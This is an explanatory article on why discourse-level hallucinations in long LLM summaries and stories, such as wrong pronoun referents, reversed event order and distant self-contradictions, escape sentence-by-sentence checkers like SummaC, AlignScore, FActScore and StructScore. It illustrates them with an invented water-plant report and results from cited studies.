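# Hallucination in long-context and long-generation tasks: why discourse-level errors are hard to detect

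## What discourse-level errors are

Large language models (LLMs) generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. They summarise long reports, answer questions about them and write stories of many thousands of words. Sometimes they make statements that are false or that nothing in the source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established knowledge about the world. In its example of the second kind, a model describes Adam Silver as the NBA commissioner, then a few sentences later calls the commissioner Stern, the name of Silver's predecessor. According to the survey, most recent research has focused on conflicts with world knowledge, although the other two kinds are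 especially likely in long texts.

Faithfulness is an output's agreement with the source text the model received, and factuality is its agreement with the world. If the source contains a mistake, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false, and silently correcting it makes the summary unfaithful. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of unfaithfulness in which the original paragraph says the Nile begins in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary says it begins in mountain ranges. The survey also counts self-contradiction as unfaithful, as when a model solving an equation reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. Self-contradiction is better treated separately, because a reader can find it without having the source.

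The Nile error is easy to find by comparing one sentence of the summary with one sentence of the source. A discourse-level error is one that a reader can recognise only by relating two or more parts of a text, often far apart. Linguists use "discourse" to mean language beyond the single sentence, where sentences refer back to earlier ones, continue a sequence of events or give reasons for other sentences.

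How far apart the parts of a discourse-level error can be depends on the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. As windows have grown, so has the distance between a sentence in the output and its evidence in the input. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, use source texts of up to 9,937 words and summaries that average about 260, so the evidence for a sentence may be almost anywhere in a text many times longer than the summary. The distance between related parts of the output has also grown. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, prompt models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A story written from a short plot has hardly any source to be faithful to, but its last chapter has to agree with its first. A long summary of a long report can contain errors across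 both distances.

### The water plant

In an invented example, engineers have written a 60-page report on a town's water plant, which draws river water through a north pump and a south pump. A language model processes the whole report and writes a 250-sentence summary. Most of the summary is right, but it contains four errors.

On page 4, the engineers write that the plant replaced the north pump in March. On page 51, they write that the new pump overheated, and that in September the plant sent it back and reinstalled the old one. The summary has the sentence "The new north pump is in use."

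The south pump has a diesel generator for power cuts, but the north pump has none. A summary describes the south pump, then turns to the north pump and continues, "It has its own diesel generator." The generator exists, but "it" refers to the wrong pump.

In the source document, a valve cracked in May, the pressure in the water main fell, and the operators shut the intake. In the summary, the operators shut the intake, the pressure fell, and a valve cracked. All three events happened, but the reversed order makes the operators look responsible for the damage they were responding to.

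(d) Sentence 12 of the summary is "Two operators are on site at night." Sentence 240 is "Because nobody is on site at night, alarms go to an engineer at home." The engineers say the first is true in winter and the second in summer, but the summary leaves out the seasons.

An error can be discourse-level even when the sentences a reader must relate are next to each other, as in (b) and (c), but distance makes such errors harder to find. In (a), the evidence is far from the sentence and split between two places 47 pages apart. A reader who finds only page 4 is worse off than one who finds nothing, because page 4 confirms the error. In (d), the sentences to be compared are far apart within the summary itself.

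### Error types

The usual vocabulary for these errors comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). FRANK is the paper's collection of 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles, in which human annotators marked each sentence as factual or not and gave the type of each error. The typology has three groups. Local errors occur within a single statement and are classified by which part of a semantic frame is wrong. A semantic frame is a schematic event or state, made up of a predicate (what happens), its main participants, and circumstances such as time and place. Discourse errors are mistakes in the links between statements. The last group covers statements that nobody can check against the source.

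The examples in the table all distort one short passage. In the passage, the FDA, the American drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had first sequenced the virus's DNA, then identified possible vaccines, and finally run successful trials. A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, though trials have begun.

| Type | Level | What is wrong | Example |
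|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Local | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Local | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Local | Time, place, manner and the like | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | Discourse | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "They" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, with no scientists mentioned before |
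| Discourse link | Discourse | The order in time, or the causal link, between statements | Scientists run human trials and then sequence the DNA |
| Out of article | Verifiability | The information is not in the source | China has started trials |
| Grammatical | Verifiability | The sentence is too broken to mean anything | The vaccine "accepted have already started" |

Pagnoni and colleagues took their articles from two news collections, XSum and CNN/DM. The XSum half of the data could not have contained discourse errors, because every summary is a single sentence, with nothing for a pronoun to point back to and no second statement to put out of order. CNN/DM summaries average three sentences, and even at that length coreference errors and entity errors were the two most frequent types. Pagnoni and colleagues also noticed that the strongest models of the day had lower error rates on CNN/DM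 because they made fewer local errors, so discourse errors made up a larger share of what remained. The rates don't apply to text written today, because those models are long out of date and the summaries were very short. The pattern is still a reason to expect that as models improve, some types of error will decline more slowly than others.

Discourse errors also occur in deployed systems. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 500 outputs from Microsoft's production systems and from benchmark systems, including ChatGPT, and found hallucinations in 34. Most of these were local. The others included a summary that called someone "she" when the source gave no gender, and an error very like (c), in which a state ports authority was unable to sell a property and a state board "subsequently" delegated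 the responsibility, when in fact the delegation came first.

Two of the water-plant errors fit the FRANK types directly: (b) is a coreference error and (c) is a discourse link error. The other two fit badly. An annotator who had page 51 in view would probably mark (a) as a predicate error, since the new pump is not in use. FRANK treats predicate errors as local, but recognizing this one requires knowing that page 51 overrides page 4. FRANK has no type for (d), a contradiction within the summary, because its types cover only conflicts between a summary and its article. Li and colleagues drew up a different list for contradictions inside stories, with 19 subtypes that include clashing dates, changed quantities and characters who forget what they know. "Discourse-level error" therefore covers not only the two FRANK discourse types but any error that cannot be detected by checking one sentence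 against one passage of evidence.

### The vocabulary of automatic checking

Programs that check text for faithfulness mostly rely on entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis follows from it. An entailment model, also called an NLI model (for "natural language inference"), classifies such a pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the three labels Wang and colleagues list. The label depends on the choice of premise. In error (a), page 4 supports "The new north pump is in use", but page 51 contradicts it. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) points out that many entailment models are small and accept at most 512 tokens. That is roughly one page of a report, so these models can't take both pages together.

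Many checkers first break the output into atomic claims. The term comes from "atomic fact", which *FActScore* (2023), a widely used measure of factual precision, defines as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". The sentence "The north pump dates from 1998 and supplies the hospital" yields two such claims, and one can be true while the other is false. Splitting the output this way makes checking more detailed, but it relies on assumptions that long texts break. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states one of them, that pieces of information in the reference source neither conflict nor overlap. Pages 4 and 51, for example, conflict unless someone reads them in order.

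Breaking up a text can also hide an error of type (b). *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a generated paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixes the lives of two men of that name, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every atomic claim, but the paragraph describes a man who never existed. The generator attached to the wrong pump is the same kind of error, with the pronoun "it" in place of the shared name and two pumps in place of the two men.

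An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess a text. Li and colleagues, for instance, use OpenAI's o4-mini to search stories for pairs of contradictory passages and quote both. Unlike an older entailment model, a judge with a large enough context window can process the whole report and the whole summary together, but it may still fail to relate the right parts.

### Why the text gives no warning

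The fault in each of the four errors lies in how parts of the text fit together, so a reader looking at one sentence sees nothing wrong. "The new north pump is in use" is plain and plausible, and it was true for six months. The generator exists, the valve did crack, and somebody is on site at night for half the year. The model has invented nothing. People who are suspicious of machine-written text tend to look for a name that doesn't belong, an impossible date, or a sentence that goes wrong halfway through, and these errors contain none of those signs.

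Better prose makes discourse-level errors harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues argue that LLMs write so well that we can no longer rely on simple surface patterns to find conflicts with the input or with earlier text. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long-context models, finds that they do well at the level of words and worse with larger units, and describes the result as "superficially fluent yet weakly consistent". Zheng and colleagues deliberately produced errors of type (c) by having a model retell true events in a shuffled order, then asked people to rate a sample of 200 such texts. Depending on how heavily the events were shuffled, the raters judged that 94 to 98 percent of the texts read smoothly and that 96 to 100 percent had changed in meaning. The model had been told to make each event follow naturally, so we can infer little from these figures about how often a smooth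 reversal happens by accident. They do show that a text can reverse cause and effect and still read smoothly.

Sentence structure helps a little in detecting coreference errors and not at all in detecting discourse link errors. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) analysed 3,138 sentences with FRANK-style error labels from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Complex sentences, built from several clause-like units, made up 89 percent of those with a coreference error, 63 percent of those with a discourse link error, and 69 percent of those without any error.

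Noticing a contradiction depends partly on the reader's memory. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) had 180 adults read 20 short stories of about 16 sentences each, one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the readers pressed a key to indicate whether it was consistent with everything before it. In one story, two friends watch men playing cards in a park, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Readers missed about 43 percent of such contradictions, while wrongly rejecting only about 4 percent of the matching sentences in the consistent versions. Forgetting explains only part of this, because in a test after the last story, about two thirds of the answers on the unillustrated contradictory stories still gave the earlier version, such as the card game. But *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*,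 reviewing earlier research, reports that a contradiction goes unnoticed when the earlier information is no longer available in memory.

These readers knew they were looking for contradictions, and about 70 words separated the two conflicting statements. In the water-plant summary, 227 sentences separate sentence 12 from sentence 240.

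## How sentence-by-sentence checking works and what it misses

Most automatic checkers take one summary sentence at a time, search the source for support, and combine the results into a single score. They never compare sentence 12 of the water-plant summary with sentence 240.

Sentence-by-sentence checking began as a way around a weakness of entailment models, which learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports pilot experiments in which these models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. It also gives a much shorter example, with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. An entailment model that received both texts whole gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. When the same model received the sentences in pairs, no document sentence scored above 0.04 as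 support for the summary's last sentence.

### From pairs to a score

1. Split the source into $M$ pieces, $D_1, \dots, D_M$. These can be sentences or longer chunks.
2. Split the output into $N$ sentences, $S_1, \dots, S_N$.
3. Run the entailment model on every pair, with $D_i$ as premise and $S_j$ as hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment, $E_{ij}$.
4. For each output sentence, keep only the highest of its $M$ scores.
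5. Combine the $N$ remaining scores into one (aggregation), usually by taking their mean or their minimum.

In the basic version of SummaC, all the pieces are single sentences and the last step is a mean:

$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

In the small example, the highest scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would score 0.985.

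Taking the maximum makes sense for a news article. A summary sentence usually comes from one place, and most of the article is about other things, so low scores elsewhere don't indicate an error. But one wrongly high score is enough to clear a sentence. Laban and colleagues built a second version to address this, which sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 ranges and is trained on 10,000 artificial examples to weight each range. On their benchmark of six collections of news summaries, the basic version reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1 percent and the second version 74.4 percent, against 69.4 percent for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50 percent.

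How much the splitting helped depended on the entailment model. With a model trained on one general entailment dataset, comparing sentences instead of whole texts raised the basic version's score from 56.4 to 70.3 percent. With a model also trained on fact-checking data, the basic version scored 72.1 percent either way. But these articles were short, averaging 33 sentences in one of the six collections. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) still lists as a limitation that entailment models do worse when the evidence spans several sentences or a whole document.

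AlignScore, which dates from 2023, keeps the maximum and the mean but uses larger source pieces and a different model. It compares each output sentence with chunks of about 350 tokens, so evidence in neighbouring sentences usually stays together:

$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i}\ \text{align}(D_i, S_j)$$

AlignScore's "align" function is a model trained on 4.7 million examples of seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, re-ran AlignScore and SummaC's second version on five of the six SummaC collections. AlignScore scored 82.9 and SummaC 80.5 in ROC-AUC, which is the chance, in percent, that a checker scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. AlignScore's developers had reported higher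 results, using some text-cleaning rules that the re-run left out. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also found odd failures within single sentences. Misspelling "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" lowered a score only from 0.99 to 0.97, while writing "2000 ft" instead of "2,000 ft" lowered another from 0.98 to 0.02. Researchers still use AlignScore, for example in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) and, alongside SummaC, in *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), which generates abstracts for biomedical papers.

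*FActScore* differs more. Its unit is the atomic claim, its verdict is yes or no, and its source is a body of reference text such as Wikipedia, so it measures factuality and not faithfulness. If $A$ is the set of atomic claims in a response and $C$ is the reference text, the response scores

$$f = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over all the prompts it answers. The sum gives every claim the same weight, however minor. Human annotators first applied the measure to short biographies by three systems of the time and found 42.5 percent of claims supported for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. An automatic version retrieves passages for each claim and prompts a language model for the verdict. The best variant for each system came within two points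 of the human total, but it was less reliable on single claims, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel out in a total. That is good enough for ranking models. Somebody who wants to find the four errors in the water-plant summary needs the single verdicts to be right.

### A false sentence that passes and a true one that fails

The table gives invented entailment scores for two sentences about the north pump. The first sentence is error (a), and the second is true because the new pump arrived in March and left in September.

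| Source page | "The new north pump is in use." | "The new north pump lasted six months." |
|---|---|---|
| Page 4 (new pump installed in March) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Page 51 (old pump reinstalled in September) | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Highest score on any other page | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.31 |

The false sentence passes easily. Page 51 contradicts it, but step 4 discards that score. A better entailment model would not help, because every score in the first column is correct. The mistake is to assume that support in one place is enough to verify a sentence.

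Checkers for AI research agents, which search for documents and write reports on them, can work the same way. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes one that cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences, selects the five most relevant chunks for a claim, and counts the claim as supported if at least one document supports it. If a small entailment model is more than 99 percent confident that a document supports the claim, the checker skips the more expensive LLM judge. Error (a) would pass at this first stage if page 4's score were slightly higher.

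An obvious fix is to count contradictions too. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) does this with a checker called HallDetect. For each atomic claim, HallDetect takes the strongest support anywhere in the source and subtracts the strongest contradiction. If page 51 contradicts "The new north pump is in use" with a probability of 0.94, the claim's score drops from 0.96 to 0.02, low enough to raise suspicion. But the true sentence "The old north pump is in use" also scores close to zero, because page 51 supports it and page 4 contradicts it. The subtraction helps detect a conflict in the source, but it doesn't show that page 51 overrides page 4.

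HallDetect can avoid this on short texts because it splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and scores each claim against all 31. One of the pieces is the whole source, so the model receives both passages together. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested it mainly on news articles of 700 to 800 words. In a 60-page report, even the smallest piece would be almost four pages long, which is too long for many entailment models.

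The true sentence in the table fails for a different reason. Page 4 gives the month of arrival and page 51 the month of departure, so neither page alone establishes that the pump lasted six months. Laban and colleagues had expected trouble with summary sentences that combine several source sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, give the example of a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text mentions the first acquisition, another mentions the second, and a third describes the healthcare strategy. Together they support the claim, but a checker that compares it with each text separately will reject it. A good summary of a long report contains many sentences like this, because much of its purpose is to bring scattered facts together.

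Even nearby context can change the scores a lot. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) scored each summary sentence against the most similar source sentences, and varied how many neighbouring source sentences they included. On summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, AlignScore's average was 0.36 with no neighbours, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. The summaries were the same each time, so much of the low first score came from missing context. SummaC's averages hardly changed. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so some of the rise could also come from false sentences wrongly scoring higher when more context was included.

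They also found that most of the methods gave lower scores to summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source, both for the court judgments and for science fiction stories. For answers drawn from several computer science papers, many of the methods gave such sentences higher scores, perhaps because different papers repeat the same claim.

Wider windows can't bring together two pages that are 47 pages apart. A checker could instead retrieve the two passages separately and join them, but it would have to recognise each passage as relevant on its own. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports that entailment models fine-tuned for the task ranked multi-sentence evidence worse than a simple similarity measure did. The suggested explanation is that these models rate a sentence with only part of the evidence as almost neutral. In the table, page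 4 scores 0.08 for the true sentence, little more than an irrelevant page.

VeriTrail has a language model select the source sentences that bear on a claim. In a second prompt, a language model judges the claim against all the selected evidence together. This could solve both problems in the table if the first step finds both pages. But Metropolitansky and Larson still evaluate each claim independently, as all the methods above do. Error (d), the contradiction about night staff, therefore goes undetected, because each of the two sentences has support in the source and no step compares them. Splitting the text also causes problems with pronouns and the order of events, as in (b) and (c).

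### What length does to the total

A checker must also combine its sentence scores into one score for the whole summary. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, so the combined score should be the minimum of the sentence scores. But even if most sentence scores are right, a longer correct summary is more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of correct sentences, and these errors are independent, a correct summary of $N$ sentences has no false alarms with probability $0.95^N$.

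| Sentences in the summary | Correct summary passes, 5% false alarms | Correct summary passes, 1% false alarms | Largest drop in the mean from one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 33% |
| 45 | 10% | 64% | 2.2% |
| 250 | about 3 in a million | 8% | 0.4% |

At 45 sentences, the minimum rule rejects nine out of ten correct summaries. To pass nine out of ten, the checker could raise only about one false alarm per 430 correct sentences. Real false alarms are not fully independent and may cluster in a difficult passage or a badly parsed table, which would leave more summaries free of them than the formula predicts. However, a 5 percent false-alarm rate is not pessimistic. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had an annotator label 492 summary sentences and compared the labels with those of five LLM judges. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of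 sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst on up to 29 percent. These figures include missed errors as well as false alarms.

The mean has the opposite problem. In a three-sentence summary, one bad sentence can lower the score by a third, but in a 45-sentence summary by only about 2 percent. That is less than the ordinary variation from false alarms. At a rate of 5 percent, a correct 45-sentence summary has 2.25 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so one more flagged sentence means very little. Laban and colleagues did find that the mean worked better than the minimum, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1 against 68.8 percent, but their summaries rarely had more than three sentences. (Human annotators who label a whole summary also seem to average, as Zhang, Feng and Zhou found.)

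HallDetect combines the two rules. It uses a geometric mean, which gives low scores more weight, and flags the whole text if any claim scores zero or less. In a long text, one low score has little effect on the geometric mean. If 44 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.93 and the geometric mean is 0.89. Most of the effect comes from the cutoff at zero, which works like a minimum. On the news summaries, HallDetect had a recall of 0.96 to 1.0 and a precision of 0.58 to 0.64, depending on which language model extracted the claims. In the version of this collection that Wang, Kulkarni and Qi describe, 122 of the 235 summaries are inconsistent. If Oukelmoun and colleagues used the same labels, flagging every summary would already give a precision of 0.52.

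A checker could give a human editor a list of flagged sentences instead of a single score. For the 250-sentence summary, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms, which an editor could review in an afternoon. But the list is useful only if it includes the real errors, and it would miss error (a).

### Weighting sentences by their place in the text

Neither the mean nor the minimum accounts for where a sentence stands in the summary. Zhong and Litman tried to use that information by parsing the summaries according to rhetorical structure theory, which divides a text into clause-like units and joins them step by step into a tree. At each join, the parser marks which part is central and which part supplements it. In "The valve cracked, although it was new", the second clause is the supplement. A unit gets a high depth score if it is central enough to represent a large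 part of the text at a join close to the root of the tree.

Among their 3,138 labelled sentences from 293 summaries, those with errors had lower depth scores than those without (t = −8.9 after adjusting for tree size). Errors were therefore more common in supporting detail than in main points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't measure how well a sentence's position in the tree predicts whether it contains an error.

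Zhong and Litman also argue that errors are more common in sentences made up of several units. This holds for coreference errors, circumstance errors (84 percent of the affected sentences had several units) and entity errors (79 percent), but not for predicate errors (67 percent, slightly below the share among error-free sentences).

Their method, StructScore, turns both observations into exponents. Let $s_i$ be the score of sentence $i$ from an existing checker, $x_i$ its depth score, $\bar{x}$ the average depth score in the summary, and $h_i$ the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, which is 0 for a sentence of one unit. Then

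$$f(s_i) = s_i^{\,1+(\bar{x}-x_i)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i^{*} = f(s_i)^{\,1+\alpha h_i}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to 1 after trying values on separate data. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an exponent above 1 lowers them. Take a sentence with a score of 0.80, a depth score 0.2 below average and a height of 2. The first formula lowers its score to 0.77 and the second to 0.45. A one-unit sentence that also starts at 0.80, but with a depth score 0.2 above average, ends up at 0.84.

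This lowers middling scores in places where errors are common, but it barely changes scores near 1. Error (a) is a one-unit sentence with a score of 0.96, and it would still get 0.95 with a depth score 0.2 below average. Zhong and Litman encountered this problem with summaries of grouped news stories, where false sentences often had high scores before re-weighting, and re-weighting made the results worse.

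The other half of StructScore changes step 1, the splitting of the source. It first cuts where the source's tree divides, rather than every 350 tokens. In one example, an article of 688 units splits at the top of its tree into units 1–648 and 649–688, and one level down the first part splits again after unit 325. The method then cuts any part still too long for the model at the usual fixed length. If the parser fails, the method splits the source by paragraph.

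The table shows ROC-AUC in percent for two checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, each with and without both halves of StructScore (splitting at the top level only). MiniCheck is a small model trained on artificial examples in which a claim needs evidence from several sentences. Here it scores each summary sentence separately, and the scores are averaged.

| Source texts | Average words | MiniCheck | MiniCheck with StructScore | AlignScore | AlignScore with StructScore |
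|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped news stories | 669 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Meeting transcripts | 1,139 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 83.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| arXiv papers | 4,407 | 78.7 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| Court opinions | 2,874 | 61.1 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 59.8 |

StructScore improves both checkers on the two kinds of scientific paper, which are the longest sources. Elsewhere the results are mixed. On grouped news stories, MiniCheck with StructScore does worse than guessing. On the 50 summaries of court opinions, StructScore raises one checker's score by 11 points and lowers the other's by 14. It would therefore be unwise to use StructScore on a new kind of document without testing it first.

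Most of MiniCheck's gain comes from the splitting. On the arXiv papers, re-weighting alone raises its result from 78.7 to 79.4, and splitting alone raises it to 85.2. Keeping related source sentences together seems to matter more than re-weighting the average afterwards. But even well-placed splits leave pages 4 and 51 in different chunks.

### Seven detectors on short and long texts

In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples, from entailment pairs with outputs averaging 11 tokens to summaries averaging 174 tokens. All four authors work for Quotient AI, whose own detector came first overall, with an accuracy of 0.82. It checks each sentence separately and flags a text if any sentence fails (the minimum rule). Emery and colleagues applied the same rule to a larger version of MiniCheck. Two other detectors, Patronus Lynx and Vectara HHEM,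 process the source and the output as continuous text.

The detectors ranked differently on short and long texts. On a standard set of short entailment pairs, the Quotient detector and MiniCheck both had an accuracy of about 0.88, ahead of HHEM at 0.83 and Lynx at 0.70. On summaries of government reports, Lynx reached 0.94 and HHEM 0.92, while the Quotient detector fell to 0.60 and MiniCheck to 0.51. Ragas, which splits the output into claims and has an LLM judge check each one, came in between at 0.70.

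The sentence-by-sentence detectors caught nearly all the wrong summaries, with recall close to 1.0, so nearly all their mistakes were false alarms. If half of the government-report summaries were correct, MiniCheck's accuracy of 0.51 means that it cleared only about 2 percent of the correct ones. The minimum rule alone does not explain this, because even if the summaries were 30 sentences long, MiniCheck would have to wrongly flag around 12 percent of correct sentences to clear so few. Emery and colleagues suspect that the detectors also lose information when they separate a sentence from the ones it refers to.

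These results don't show that Lynx or HHEM would find an error like (a). Emery and colleagues made their wrong summaries by pairing a real summary with an unrelated document, so nearly every sentence in them is unsupported. They also shuffled the chunks of each source and added ten irrelevant chunks to the correct examples only, which makes correct summaries harder to recognize as correct. The long examples mainly test whether a detector can avoid flagging a correct summary, and a detector could score well on them without relating two distant passages.

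## Errors that exist only between sentences

In error (b), the summary turns to the north pump and continues, "It has its own diesel generator." Taken alone, this sentence is neither true nor false, because "it" could mean either pump. An entailment model still has to score it, and the sentence will probably pass because the engineers mention a pump with a diesel generator somewhere in the report.

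*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example from a generated biography. The claim "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed when a language model checked it without the surrounding text, but failed when the names were filled in, as "Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for the newspaper of Wesleyan University."

### Rewriting sentences to stand alone

Filling in names is the simplest form of decontextualization. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki et al., 2021) defines a rewritten sentence as valid if a reader can interpret it without context and it is true in exactly the cases in which the original is true when read after the sentences before it. In the paper's example, "Their best result thus far" becomes "The Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup". The rewrite replaces "their" with the team's name and adds the competition, which the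 original left unstated.

Rewriting turns (b) into "The north pump has its own diesel generator." The engineers say it has none, so an ordinary sentence-level check can now detect the error. But the rewriter has to take the missing name from the summary, not the source. A language model with access to the engineers' report might replace "it" with "the south pump" because that makes the sentence true, and the check would then miss the summary's error.

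Some sentences are hard to rewrite so that they stand alone. Choi and colleagues asked annotators to try this with more than 11,000 Wikipedia sentences. About 31 percent needed no change and 60 percent needed small edits. The annotators gave up on the other 9 percent, often because the sentence was part of a story or relied heavily on the few sentences before it. The figures would probably be worse for other kinds of text. Choi and colleagues left out plot summaries for this reason, and they had found in a pilot study that news and literary texts were much harder to rewrite than encyclopedia text.

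Newer pipelines make some allowance for sentences that can't be decontextualized. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to stop and output "Cannot be decontextualized" if a sentence still has several reasonable meanings. *TriQua* (2026) uses an LLM judge to test the extracted claims. The judge first reads each claim without the source and lists every word that refers to something outside the claim.

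### What rewriting costs

Wanner and colleagues measured how much a factuality score depends on the way text is split and rewritten before it is checked. They checked the same biographies, written by 12 language models, against Wikipedia in several ways. When they only split the text into claims, 33 percent of the claims passed. When they split the text and then rewrote each claim, 46 percent passed. The highest figure, 62 percent, came from rewriting each sentence, splitting it into claims, and giving the checker each claim along with the rewritten sentence.

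In one claim-by-claim comparison, rewriting changed about 16 percent of verdicts from false to true and 3 percent from true to false. In almost half of the newly approved claims, rewriting had replaced a pronoun. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" was judged false until "she" became "Susan Sarandon". An unresolved pronoun can therefore lead a checker to reject a true claim as well as accept a false one. However, Wanner and colleagues had no human verdicts for the comparison, so some of the new approvals may be mistakes. Rewriting before splitting can also inflate the score by repeating claims. From one biography of Dr. Dre, it produced several versions of the claim that he was a rapper, and each counted separately.

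A rewriter can also add a false detail to a claim. The claim "He began his wrestling career" was true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the rewritten version gave him an alias that belongs to a different wrestler, so the claim failed verification. Wanner and colleagues' own method, DnDScore, avoids this by checking only the short claim, with the rewritten version as background, and the claim about Guerrera was marked as supported.

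Adding a detail to a claim can make the claim harder to support, even if the detail is true. If a rewriter expands "the south pump" to "the south pump, which stands nearest the river", a page about generators that doesn't mention the river no longer fully supports the claim. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a rewritten claim should identify its subject uniquely. Among the versions that do so, they prefer the one that the largest number of possible source texts would support.

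Gunjal and Durrett tested two rewriting prompts on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They generated artificial evidence that supported the original claim but left out one of the added details, then judged by hand whether the addition had been necessary. The more cautious prompt had added too much to 1.7 percent of the claims, and the freer one to 9.6 percent. At these rates, if the 250-sentence summary of the water plant yields 750 claims, between 13 and 72 of them could fail because of an unnecessary added detail.

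### Two people with one name

Replacing a pronoun with a name identifies a person only if no one else has that name. The biography of "Dick Hanley" in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* combines the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the death year of an American football figure, 1970. Writing "Dick Hanley" in every claim does not show which man the claim is about.

Chiang and Lee, who wrote that paper, propose a modified score called D-FActScore. It first sorts the claims into groups, so that claims which an uninformed reader would take to be about the same person are together. It then finds the single Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and checks all the claims in the group against that page only. If $A$ is the set of all claims, $A_1, \dots, A_N$ are the groups and $C_i^*$ is the page for group $i$, the score is

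$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a \in A_i}\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*]$$

The paragraph reads like the life of one man, so all its claims about Dick Hanley are grouped together. If the swimmer's page is the best match for the group, the claim that he died in 1970 fails when checked against that page.

Chiang and Lee tested how often language models merge people who share a name. They collected 500 such names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, they gave the models five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

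| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu (13B) | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 chat (13B) | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

These models date from 2023, and current ones may mix up people far less often, but it still matters that the two scores rank the models differently. Llama copied more sentences directly from the passages than Tulu did, so its individual claims were more accurate, but it also combined more of them into biographies that matched no real person. An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to do the sorting, ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, but it found a drop of only 9 points for Llama, compared with the annotators' 16.

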